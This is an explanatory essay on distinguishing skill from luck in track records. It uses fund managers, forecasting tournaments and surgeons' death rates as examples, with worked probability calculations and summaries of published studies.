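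Simple league tables give less encouraging results, although some of them prove less than they seem to. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (2026) reports that 67% of actively managed funds that buy large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Its *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that, outside funds for small companies, no American share fund in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025. An average fund, with a 25% chance of reaching the top quarter each year, would do so only once in 256 tries. Even a manager with a 40% chance each year would succeed only once in 39, so a category with a few dozen top funds could easily contain several skilled managers and still have no fund that stayed in the top quarter throughout.

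Only 4.5% of the large-company funds that performed in the top half in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. But of those in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for both of the next two years, about twice the rate expected by chance. These shorter streaks may reflect skill, or investors may have favored the same kind of company for a few years.

### The advisor with a famous call

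A leader may first hear of an advisor because of one striking success, such as predicting a coup or a financial crash that nearly everyone else missed. Suppose 1,000 unskilled commentators each make one bold prediction, with a 1 in 500 chance of being right. On average, two will be right, and there is an 86% chance that at least one will be.

Now suppose that 50 of the commentators are skilled and that each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. On average, 0.5 skilled and 1.9 ordinary commentators will succeed. The probability that a successful commentator is skilled is therefore 0.5/2.4, or about 21%, compared with 5% before the prediction. A correct call is evidence of skill, with a likelihood ratio of 5, but as with the unbeaten generals, the prior must be the share of skilled people among everyone who started.

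The leader also needs to know how many predictions the advisor made. If crashes happen in one year out of ten, someone who predicts a crash every year for a decade has a 65% chance of being right at least once. Newspapers may mention only the success, so the leader should ask for the full list of predictions before interviewing anyone.

Even a skilled advisor usually comes to attention through a record that exaggerates their skill, because good luck helped them get noticed. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) adjusts the estimated alphas of five apparent outperformers, chosen from 371 bond funds, to account for their being selected for high results.

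### Returns that hide a disaster

In the cases so far, luck makes a record fluctuate, and an investor can use the fluctuations to estimate how much of the result is noise. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows how a manager without skill can avoid almost all of these fluctuations by taking on the risk of a disaster that probably won't happen while investors are watching.

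Suppose that a manager has $100 million and wants to appear to earn 10% a year more than a safe investment. The manager finds an event with a 1 in 11 chance of happening, such as a sharp fall in the stock market, and sells options that will pay buyers $110 million if it occurs. A fair price for the options is $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million. If the event doesn't happen, the manager reports a 10% gain, and if it does, the buyers take everything. (For simplicity, this ignores the return on the safe investment itself.)

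The bet is fair, because a 10 in 11 chance of $110 million is worth exactly $100 million. More generally, a manager can imitate an excess return of m for a year with probability 1/(1 + m). Imitating 10% for five years succeeds with probability

1 / 1.1⁵ = 0.62

If 1,000 unskilled managers tried this, about 620 would have perfect five-year records. The true volatility of each year's return is about 32 percentage points, but the survivors' returns would not vary at all. Their information ratios would therefore appear infinite, and all of them would pass a t-test for skill.

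A skilled manager who could earn the same 10% every year would always have this record, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.62, or 1.61. If one manager in five is skilled and the others use this trick, five perfect years raise the probability of skill from 20% to only 29%. It would take 32 years for the share of imitators with a perfect record to fall below 5%.

The likelihood ratio of 1.61 is also the multiple by which the fund has grown, and this is not a coincidence. Someone who makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20, because a higher chance would make the expected value exceed $1. An investor who wants to rule out every series of fair bets at the 5% level must therefore wait until the fund has grown to 20 times what the safe investment would have produced. The much shorter waits in the table of information ratios are based on the assumption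 that past ups and downs reveal how large the risks are.

Delaying a manager's bonus for five years doesn't solve the problem, since the imitator still has a 62% chance of collecting it. Foster and Young proved that no payment scheme based only on returns can reward skilled managers while keeping out unskilled ones. Investors also need to see what the manager owns and how the strategy works. In this example, a list of the options sold would show them the danger on the first day.

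### How long a clean record must be

An advisor can produce the same kind of record without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose an advisor recommends threatening a rival power whenever there is a dispute. The rival usually backs down, which the government values at 1 unit a year, but each year there is a 2% chance of a war that would mean a loss of 100 units. The policy loses about 1 unit a year on average. Yet it has a 92% chance of getting through a four-year term without a war, and an 82% chance of getting through ten years, in which case its record will show a gain of 10 units. Venture capital has the opposite pattern, with frequent small losses and rare large gains, so an ordinary record there usually looks worse than the true average.

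After n years without a disaster, the leader can calculate the largest yearly risk p that is still plausible. A risk of p would produce n clean years with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the limit is approximately

p = 3/n

Ten years without a disaster are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 30%, or 26% by the exact formula. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes about 300 disaster-free years.

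| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of a clean four-year term | Chance of ten clean years | Clean years needed to rule out a risk this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99% | 2,995 |

Comparing two advisors is just as hard. If one runs a 1% yearly risk of disaster and the other 2%, the safer one is only 1.1 times as likely to have ten clean years. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk is constant and the years are independent, but a long peace under one rival leader may be weak evidence of the risk under the next.

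If a catastrophe brings down a government, that government's record drops out of view, as a defeated general's does, so the leader has to include fallen governments when comparing records.

For these risks, the leader can learn more from how the policy works than from its results. Foster and Young's remedy for investors was to inspect the manager's holdings. The equivalent for a government is to ask what would have to go wrong, how likely each step is and what would stop it. Near misses can also help. If a policy produces ten serious near misses for every war, the near misses will show up much sooner, but the leader still needs other evidence of how often one becomes a war.

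### Tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

Asking advisors for probabilities seems to offer a way around this. An advisor who puts the yearly risk of war at 0.1% has at least made a claim that someone can check. One common check is calibration. For example, about 30% of the events to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance should happen.

Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If recessions begin in one year out of ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance every year will be calibrated without knowing when one is coming. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the process, not even how often the event usually occurs, can become calibrated in the long run whatever happens.

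A simpler version that Foster published in 1999 shows how. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain using only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Each morning, the forecaster checks the past results for each number. Forecasts of 0% can't have been too high and forecasts of 100% can't have been too low, so unless some number has been exactly right, some pair of neighbouring numbers has a lower one that has been too low and a higher one that has been too high. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with the odds set so that the expected corrections to past errors balance whether or not it rains. Over time, the errors become small compared with the number of forecasts.

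Other tests have the same weakness. In *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) showed this for any test that ends after a fixed number of events and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. A forecaster who knows the test's rules but not the probabilities can almost always pass it too.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature, which chooses the weather. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could repeat them and almost always pass. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the order doesn't matter when both sides can choose at random. So some randomized method of forecasting almost always passes, whatever nature does.

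*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended this to tests with no fixed end, provided a forecaster's failure depends only on the forecasts and results so far. Some other tests can reject ignorant forecasters, but they require the forecaster to supply a complete theory in advance, including forecasts for situations that never arise, and there is no limit on how long they may take.

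These theorems prove that such a strategy exists, but it may be hard to find. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving very hard computational problems. Limiting forecasters to strategies they can compute in a reasonable time therefore restores some of the test's value. Another solution is to accept only theories simple enough to learn from limited data, because the proofs rely on letting the forecaster claim that nature might follow any pattern.

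Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that when one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert unless their forecasts are nearly the same. The test multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to what actually happened and compares the two products. The uninformed expert's product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the informed expert's, for the same reason that someone making fair bets rarely turns $1 into $20.

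Suppose the informed expert correctly gives each of a series of independent events a 70% chance, while the ignorant one always says 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the informed expert's lead by 1.4, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.6. On average, the lead takes about 36 events to reach 20 to 1.

The comparison can't show that the winner knows much, because one of two ignorant experts may also win. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed checking whether each expert remains calibrated when the events are grouped by the other experts' forecasts. Someone who always forecasts a 10% chance of recession would fail if recessions were much more common in years when a rival forecast 40%. Both tests require the experts to forecast the same events.

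## Forecasting tournaments: comparing people on the same questions

In a forecasting tournament, every contestant gives probabilities for the same list of events, so their records can be compared directly. Most of the questions resolve within weeks or months, the answers are clear, and there may be a hundred or more questions in a year. This makes it easier to tell skill from luck than in almost any other setting where people judge world affairs.

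The best-known tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded five university groups to forecast hundreds of events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives examples of the questions, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea and whether the gap between Spanish and German bond yields would widen. The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, collected forecasts from thousands of online volunteers and won.

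### The Brier score

Most tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of holding scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it holds and 0.7² = 0.49 if it collapses. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments double these numbers, so that the worst possible score is 2.)

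If the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term reflects how unpredictable the event is and is the same for everyone. The second is the penalty for the forecaster's error, which is zero when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. If the ceasefire really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 60% and 80% both have an expected score of 0.22.

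Because the score squares errors, an error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01. The difference between a 10% and a 20% chance of a war breaking out could matter a great deal to a government, but it barely affects the score.

### A small cost and a lot of luck

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, worked out how long chance can hide an error of that size. Suppose every event has a 50% chance. A forecaster who knows this scores 0.25 every time. Another always says 60%, and scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. The second forecaster's average is worse by 0.01, but each score falls 0.1 above or below that average, so the effect of luck on one question is ten times as large as the effect of the error.

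Over 100 questions, the noise in the average falls to 0.1/√100 = 0.01, the same size as the worse forecaster's expected disadvantage per question. That forecaster then has a 16% chance of finishing ahead of someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is still 2%.

The same calculation works for other errors. An error of e adds a penalty of e² per question, and the noise in the average over n questions is e/√n. Halving the error therefore quadruples the number of questions needed, much as halving an advisor's edge did.

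| Forecaster's error on every question | Chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions | Over 400 questions | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 31% | 16% | 2,474 |
| 10 points | 16% | 2% | 619 |
| 20 points | 2% | under 0.01% | 155 |

*All events have a 50% chance. The last column uses the same 5% test as the earlier calculation for advisors.*

The comparison behind these figures is unusually easy because one of the two forecasters is perfect, but it uses the noisiest kind of question. If every event had a 90% chance of happening, detecting a 10-point error would take about 223 questions instead of 619, although people may well make smaller errors on such questions.

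### Why it helps to share questions

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so in practice an organiser can only compare forecasters with one another. If two forecasters say q and q′, and X is 1 or 0 depending on what happens, the difference between their scores on that question is

(q − X)² − (q′ − X)² = (q − q′)(q + q′ − 2X)

Only X depends on luck, and it is multiplied by twice the disagreement between the forecasters. The variance of the difference is therefore 4(q − q′)²p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the variance can't exceed (q − q′)², whatever the true probability is. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the difference in average scores over N questions is at most

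δ/√N

where δ is the typical disagreement (strictly, the root mean square). Two forecasters who typically differ by 10 points over 100 questions have a noise of at most 0.01 in the gap between their averages. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a gap of more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, makes it very unlikely that they are equally good.

Having forecasters answer the same questions removes most of the luck from the comparison. If an event has a 70% chance and two forecasters say 70% and 80%, the outcome can change the first forecaster's score by 0.40 and the second's by 0.60, but the gap between their scores by only 0.20. If they answered separate questions of this kind, each would have to answer 13 times as many to give an equally good estimate of the gap.

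If forecasters answer different questions, one might also get easier ones. A person who knows only how often it rains will average a score of 0.25 in a place where it rains every other day, and 0.09 where it rains one day in ten. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events.

Luck can still be correlated across questions about the same crisis. If two forecasters disagree about whether a government will survive, the outcome may settle several questions in favour of one of them. If the average correlation in luck between questions is only 0.02, 400 questions provide about as much information as 45 independent ones.

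### Why the winner often isn't the best

MacKay won the first of a series of World Cup forecasting tournaments at the University of York's mathematics department in 2010. The winning margin over 64 matches was 0.002, a tenth of the margin needed under the rule of thumb, and the runner-up had copied bookmakers' odds. MacKay thinks the winners of these tournaments were probably lucky.

Adding contestants makes the problem worse. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts were off by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random. That amount increased evenly from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

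In one-to-one comparisons, a forecaster with 10-point errors beat one with 15-point errors 78% of the time and one with 20-point errors 92% of the time. But the very best never won the whole tournament, and its winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant.

The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. Contestants with errors of about 10 points gave many different sets of forecasts, and a few of them happened to err in the direction of what occurred. For example, if all 100 events have a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster gets a total score of exactly 25. Contestants with 10-point errors average 26, but the luckiest of many such contestants will score around 23.

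The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous made everyone worse, with errors from 15 to 45 points, the best forecasters became the most likely to win, though they still won less often than one might expect. The simulation also assumes that contestants make independent errors. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their forecasts vary less and the effect is probably weaker than in the simulation.

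*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues, 2020) reports an online contest in which 57 participants gave probabilities for all 64 matches. A statistical model finished first. Inácio and colleagues then assumed that the model's probabilities were exactly right, used them to simulate 100,000 World Cups, and scored everyone's original forecasts on each one. Even with the correct probabilities, the model won only 28% of the simulated contests.

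It would have needed about 576 matches, or nine World Cups of that size, for a 95% chance of winning. The third-place entry, an average of odds from betting sites, gave probabilities closer to its rivals'. When its probabilities were the true ones, it won only 5.8% of the imaginary World Cups and needed about 1,024 matches for a 95% chance.

Inácio and colleagues also tried copying whoever was in first place before each match, a rule that a busy leader might find natural. It finished 40th out of 71 entries. Averaging the forecasts of the current top 20 finished 17th, and averaging everyone's finished about 12th.

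### Skill that lasts

In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' results one year were a good predictor of their results the next, which they would not be if tournaments measured only luck. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). At the end of each season, the project labelled the top 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters". The correlation between forecasters' performance in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which takes the figures from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*.

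If skill stays constant and luck doesn't carry over from year to year, the correlation between two years equals the reliability of one year's record. On those assumptions, about 65% of the variation between records was due to lasting differences between people, compared with 5% for a venture capital fund. The other 35% leads to regression to the mean, so a forecaster whose score was far above average one year could expect to keep about two thirds of that lead the next.

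If each yearly record was based on 100 independent questions, the shrinkage rule adds about 54 questions with average scores to everyone's record. A record of five questions would have a reliability of 0.09, and one of 20 questions would have 0.27. Reaching 0.9 would take nearly 500 questions, about as many as the project asked in four years.

The 70% figure is harder to interpret. If scores follow a normal curve, with a correlation of 0.65 only about 27% of the top 2% should still be there a year later. One likely reason the reported figure is higher is that the project put its superforecasters into elite teams. Forecasters who worked in teams and shared information were more accurate, so some of the superforecasters' later success probably came from their teammates. The 70% may also include people who did not finish in the top 2% again.

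Effort may also explain some of the lasting differences in accuracy between forecasters. The volunteers were free to lose interest, and those who updated their forecasts more often tended to do better. A head of government's advisors presumably all work hard, so a year of questions would probably distinguish between them less well.

*Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a study of public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic, found almost no correlation between people's results in two successive tournaments. But only nine people took part in both, so the estimated correlation can easily be off by 0.6. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether skill persists.

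Forecasting skill seems to carry over between subjects. AI Impacts quotes the project's finding that people who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others. The skill carries over less clearly to long-range forecasts. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, and many strategic decisions take at least that long to resolve. Giving good advice also involves more than predicting events.

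### Finding a good group without finding the best person

A tournament can identify a group of good forecasters even if it can't identify the best one, because the group's members are far above average but close to one another in skill. Suppose that 3,000 people compete, skill follows a normal curve, and a season's results have a reliability of 0.65. Someone who barely makes the top 2% has more than a 99% chance of being better than average, but the winner has only about a 60% chance of being better than the runner-up.

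Under these assumptions, only about 43% of the people labeled "top 2%" truly belong in the top 2%, although about 85% belong in the top 10%. That is good enough for most purposes. A leader who can consult several of these people and average their forecasts doesn't need to know which of them is best.

This also explains why Aldous's result is compatible with the project's. In the simulation, a forecaster with 10-point errors beat one with 30-point errors 99% of the time in a one-to-one contest. The paradox concerns who comes first among hundreds, and the project's selection didn't depend on that. Aldous does warn against treating success in one tournament as strong evidence of ability. A second year's results are a better test, since they weren't used to select anyone.

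### Judging forecasters before the results arrive

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) point out in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* that past accuracy is the best single predictor of future accuracy. But a track record takes time to accumulate, so researchers have looked for signs of skill that are available sooner. The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters tended to have high cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, according to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015).

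Tests of reasoning can therefore save time. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,194 people a set of cognitive tests and 36 forecasting questions. The correlation between test results and forecasting accuracy was about 0.67. In a study of 170 people, the full set of tests took about 103 minutes and had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy, while a selection that took 17 minutes had a correlation of 0.61. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87.

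Such tests would probably be less useful for choosing between senior advisors. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tests revealed more about weak forecasters than strong ones. Correlations also weaken when candidates are similar in ability. If their test scores vary half as much as those of the general sample, a correlation of 0.67 falls to about 0.41.

Another approach, proxy scoring, compares each forecast with the crowd's average forecast instead of the outcome. If the crowd says 30% and a forecaster says 40%, the proxy score is 0.1² = 0.01. This works when the crowd is accurate, because someone close to the crowd is then usually close to the truth. The organiser can calculate the score the same day, even for a question that won't resolve for 20 years.

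However, proxy scoring can't identify someone who is right when everyone else is wrong, and it gives a perfect score to anyone who copies the crowd. Copying can work even when forecasts are scored against outcomes. The forecasting website Metaculus awarded points in a way that rewarded people for answering many questions. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) thought that someone could reach the site's top 100 within a few months just by repeating the community's median forecast. An advisor who copies the consensus may have an excellent score but adds nothing to the advice already available to a leader.

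Forecasters' written explanations also give evidence of their skill. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) found that skilled forecasters expressed more uncertainty and were more open-minded in their explanations. For *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had an AI language model rate 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics, oversimplifying or showing extreme confidence. They combined the ratings into a single score.

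Across forecasters, the score correlated at 0.51 with accuracy over a season. For single forecasts the correlation was 0.19, partly because one outcome is noisy. On a later set of forecasts about events the AI model couldn't have known about, the correlations were almost as high, at 0.46 and 0.16.

A correlation of 0.51 means that the score explains about a quarter of the variation in a season's results, some of which is luck. If a season of 100 questions has a reliability of 0.65, the reasoning score is roughly as informative as the results of 36 questions. That would be a large improvement for an advisor with five resolved decisions. But the score was based on many explanations from each person, and a single memo would be much less informative.

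The score was better at identifying weak forecasters than at finding the best. Accuracy rose by 0.24 on the study's scale across the lowest third of scores, but by only 0.08 across the highest third. So a leader could use this kind of score to rule out poor advisors, but not to choose confidently between two good ones.

When other forecasters rated a sample of the explanations for usefulness, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with a forecaster's accuracy, compared with 0.50 for the AI-based score on the same sample. The raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to whether a particular forecast was accurate. Advisors who know how explanations are scored could learn to write ones that score well without reasoning any better. The volunteers in these tournaments had no reason to try this.

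### When only the winner gets a prize

The Brier score encourages honest forecasts from people who want the best expected score, but someone who wants to finish first can benefit from exaggerating. Suppose one question remains, about an event with a 60% chance, and the runner-up is 0.10 behind the leader in total score. If both say 60%, the runner-up is certain to lose. If the runner-up says 80% instead and the event happens, the leader scores 0.16 and the runner-up 0.04, so the runner-up gains 0.12 and wins. The exaggerated forecast makes the runner-up's expected score worse by 0.04 but raises the chance of winning from zero to 60%.

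The leader may also have a reason to be dishonest. In the 2010 tournament, MacKay protected a lead by making his last few forecasts more cautious than the probabilities he had calculated. They were almost the same as the bookmakers' probabilities, which, it turned out, the runner-up had been submitting all along. The department later switched to a scoring rule that gives minus infinity to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Some players still gambled everything at the end and received that score.

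Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five questions and 30 other players, in which one forecaster knew the true probabilities. That forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when forecasting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the forecasts. The simulated benefit of distorting a single forecast became much smaller after about ten questions. Short records are therefore both the noisiest and the easiest to improve by gambling, which is a problem for anyone judging advisors by a few large decisions.

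Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because not sharing was better for them. A government that ranks its advisors against one another could have the same problem.

Even without prizes, a small mistake in the scoring can reward bad forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen describe a rule, used by Good Judgment Open and similar websites, that averaged a forecaster's daily scores over the time a question stayed open. For example, a question might have a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks, and otherwise resolve "no" after a year. The first two weeks then make up the whole score if the answer is yes, but only 2/52 of it if the answer is no. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by saying 74% for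 those two weeks.

MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to the current ranking, and making any bonus proportional to the score. A head of government can't divide one job in proportion to Brier scores, so advisors who want the job will still have some reason to gamble. But if they submit all their forecasts before any results come in, they won't know whether they are behind and need to take the risk.

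## Surgeons: pooling results across kinds of operation

Unlike forecasters in a tournament, who can all answer the same questions, surgeons operate on different patients, so comparisons between them usually use the risk-adjusted death rate. This is the number of a surgeon's patients who died, divided by the number expected to die given their age and health, and multiplied by the average death rate. Deaths are easy to count and mostly happen within weeks of surgery, but they are rare, and many surgeons do a particular operation only a few times a year.

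Governments have published death rates anyway. New York State required public reporting of heart surgery results from 1989. In Britain, the pressure to publish came from an inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where concerns about excess deaths had gone unaddressed for years (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 2026). In late 2012, the medical director of the National Health Service (NHS) announced league tables of English surgeons. According to Maddern's *Public reporting of surgeons' performance* (2013), the aim was to expose "variation and unacceptable practice". The first death rates for individual surgeons came out in June 2013.

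### How many operations it takes

A month later, Kate Walker and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* that most of these figures could not reliably identify poorly performing surgeons. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) summarises the study, which covered heart surgery, hip fracture surgery, bowel cancer surgery and the removal of the oesophagus or stomach. Walker and colleagues calculated how many operations a 5% significance test needs to detect a surgeon whose patients die at twice the national rate.

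Heart surgeons typically did about 100 operations a year, and bowel cancer surgeons about 10. The typical bowel cancer surgeon would have needed ten times as many for even 60% power. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes*, caseloads for oesophagus and stomach surgery were about a tenth of the number needed for 70% power, while those for heart and hip fracture surgery were closer to half.

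Over three years, about three quarters of heart and hip fracture surgeons did enough operations for poor performance to show in the figures. Only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons and 9% of oesophagus and stomach surgeons did. Using five years of data raised the latter two shares to about a third.

The formula used earlier for advisors shows why rare deaths cause so much trouble. When the average death rate p is small and the aim is to detect a rate of 2p, the formula simplifies to

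n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842 × √2)² / p ≈ 8 / p

A surgeon must therefore do enough operations for an average colleague to have had about eight deaths. At a death rate of 4% that means 200 operations, and at 0.4% it means 2,000.

Whole hospitals do more operations than single surgeons, but often still too few to tell skill from luck. In *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality*, Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) worked out the minimum number needed for each of seven kinds of operation, and compared it with the number American hospitals did in three years.

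| Operation | Cases needed to detect a doubled death rate | Share of hospitals with that many in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Brain surgery (craniotomy) | 64 | 33% |
| Removal of the oesophagus | 77 | 1% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas | 86 | 2% |
| Children's heart surgery | 138 | 25% |
| Repair of an abdominal aneurysm | 195 | 8% |
| Coronary bypass | 219 | 90% |
| Hip replacement | 2,668 | under 1% |

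The average death rate was 10.7% for craniotomy and 0.3% for hip replacement. At those rates, the full formula with 80% power gives 64 and about 2,670 operations, so the calculation seems to be the same one that gave 37 decisions for a 70% advisor.

### Why "not an outlier" doesn't mean "safe"

Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, studied the figures the NHS published for six kinds of operation. The median bowel surgeon had done 55 colon cancer operations in three years, and nationally 3% of patients died within 90 days. With 55 operations, there was only about a 20% chance of detecting a surgeon whose death rate was three times the national rate. By their method, a surgeon with 55 operations would exceed the upper limit only after seven deaths. A surgeon with the national death rate would expect one or two deaths, and a surgeon with three times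 that rate would expect about five.

For weight-loss and thyroid surgery, fewer than one patient in a thousand died. A surgeon would probably retire before doing enough of these operations to give a good chance of detecting a death rate even five times the average.

Across all six kinds of operation, only one surgeon failed to get an acceptable rating, but an acceptable rating gives little reassurance. If one bowel surgeon in 20 has triple the average death rate, then with 20% power, 80% of these dangerous surgeons get the same "within the expected range" result as nearly all the ordinary ones. An acceptable rating therefore lowers the probability that a surgeon is dangerous from 5% to only about 4%.

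The test checks for strong evidence against a surgeon, which is rare with so few operations. But patients want to know whether a surgeon is good, and it is easy to mistake a lack of evidence against a surgeon for evidence that the surgeon is good. Official wording has encouraged this mistake. A 2003 national report on British heart surgeons listed each one as meeting the professional society's standard if the surgeon's death rate was inside a 99.99% interval around the average, according to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*. An average surgeon has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling above that interval, so a surgeon can be considerably worse than average and still meet the standard.

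Strict limits reduce false alarms, which can end a surgeon's career, but they also miss more bad surgeons. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* calculates that if the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, a surgeon who does 50 pancreas operations a year must have more than five times the average death rate to count as an outlier. Such a limit is sensible for deciding whom to accuse, but staying within it doesn't show that a surgeon's work is acceptable.

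Even a perfect record can be misleading. Hospitals that had reported no deaths from pancreatic cancer surgery later had a death rate of 11.2%, compared with 8.7% at other hospitals, according to the medical news site MDedge. The hospitals with no deaths had done fewer operations, so they had less chance of recording a death. Hospitals that seldom do this operation also tend to do it worse.

### General and specific skill

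One way to get more evidence about a surgeon is to look at the other operations that surgeon does. How much this helps depends on how far skill carries over. A simple model divides it into two parts:

skill at an operation = general skill + skill specific to that operation

General skill might include judging which patients are fit for surgery, and specific skill might include practice at joining a particular kind of vessel. Suppose general skill has variance g² across surgeons, each specific skill has variance s², and the parts are unrelated. The correlation between a surgeon's skills at two operations is then

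c = g² / (g² + s²)

Now suppose a patient needs operation A, and the surgeon has a record at operation B with reliability R. The correlation between that record and the surgeon's skill at B is √R, because R is the share of the variation in records that is due to skill. The correlation between the record and skill at A is lower, at c√R. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in skill at A that the record explains:

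share explained = c²R

If R = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the share is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. More data on operation B would raise R towards 1, but the share could not exceed c², which is 25%.

The same limit applies to advisors. In the earlier example, where true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a reliability of 0.8 took 100 decisions. If skill in trade talks has a correlation of 0.5 with skill in advising on wars, a record of 100 trade negotiations is about as informative as six decisions on war. An unlimited number of negotiations would be about as informative as eight. When an advisor has only five resolved decisions on war, adding the 100 negotiations still helps, raising the share of variation explained from 17% to 31%.

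Using several other kinds of operation helps more, because the specific skills partly average out. With unlimited data on m other kinds, the share explained is

mc² / (1 + (m − 1)c)

At c = 0.5, this is 25% for one other kind and 45% for ten, and it approaches 50% as m grows. The c² limit still holds if c is replaced by the correlation with average skill across the other operations, which approaches 0.71 as m grows. So you can learn more about an advisor from a moderate number of results on each of ten kinds of decision than from a huge number on one kind.

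### Does quality carry over?

Staiger, Dimick and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Empirically Derived Composite Measures of Surgical Performance*, with data on 53,120 Medicare patients who had an aortic valve replaced in 2000 and 2001. Medicare is the US public insurance scheme for older people. They estimated the reliability of several measures of hospital performance and, after removing the effect of chance, each measure's correlation with the hospital's true death rate for valve replacement.

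| Measure | Reliability (R) | Correlation (c) | c²R | Share explained in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths after aortic valve replacement | 0.34 | 1.00 | 34% | 35% |
| Deaths after coronary bypass | 0.55 | 0.83 | 38% | 39% |
| Deaths after mitral valve replacement | 0.20 | 1.00 | 20% | 21% |
| Deaths after opening arteries with a catheter | 0.58 | 0.49 | 14% | 15% |
| Deaths after aneurysm repair | 0.21 | 0.33 | 2% | 2% |
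| Complications after aortic valve replacement | 0.62 | 0.32 | 6% | 7% |

*Share of the true variation between hospitals in aortic valve deaths that each measure explains, from Staiger and colleagues, with c²R calculated for comparison.*

A hospital's deaths after bypass surgery were a slightly better guide to its quality at valve replacement than its deaths after valve replacement. Hospitals did far more bypasses, and the two skills were closely related. (The correlation of 1.00 for mitral valves is an estimate from noisy data, and the two skills are unlikely to be identical.)

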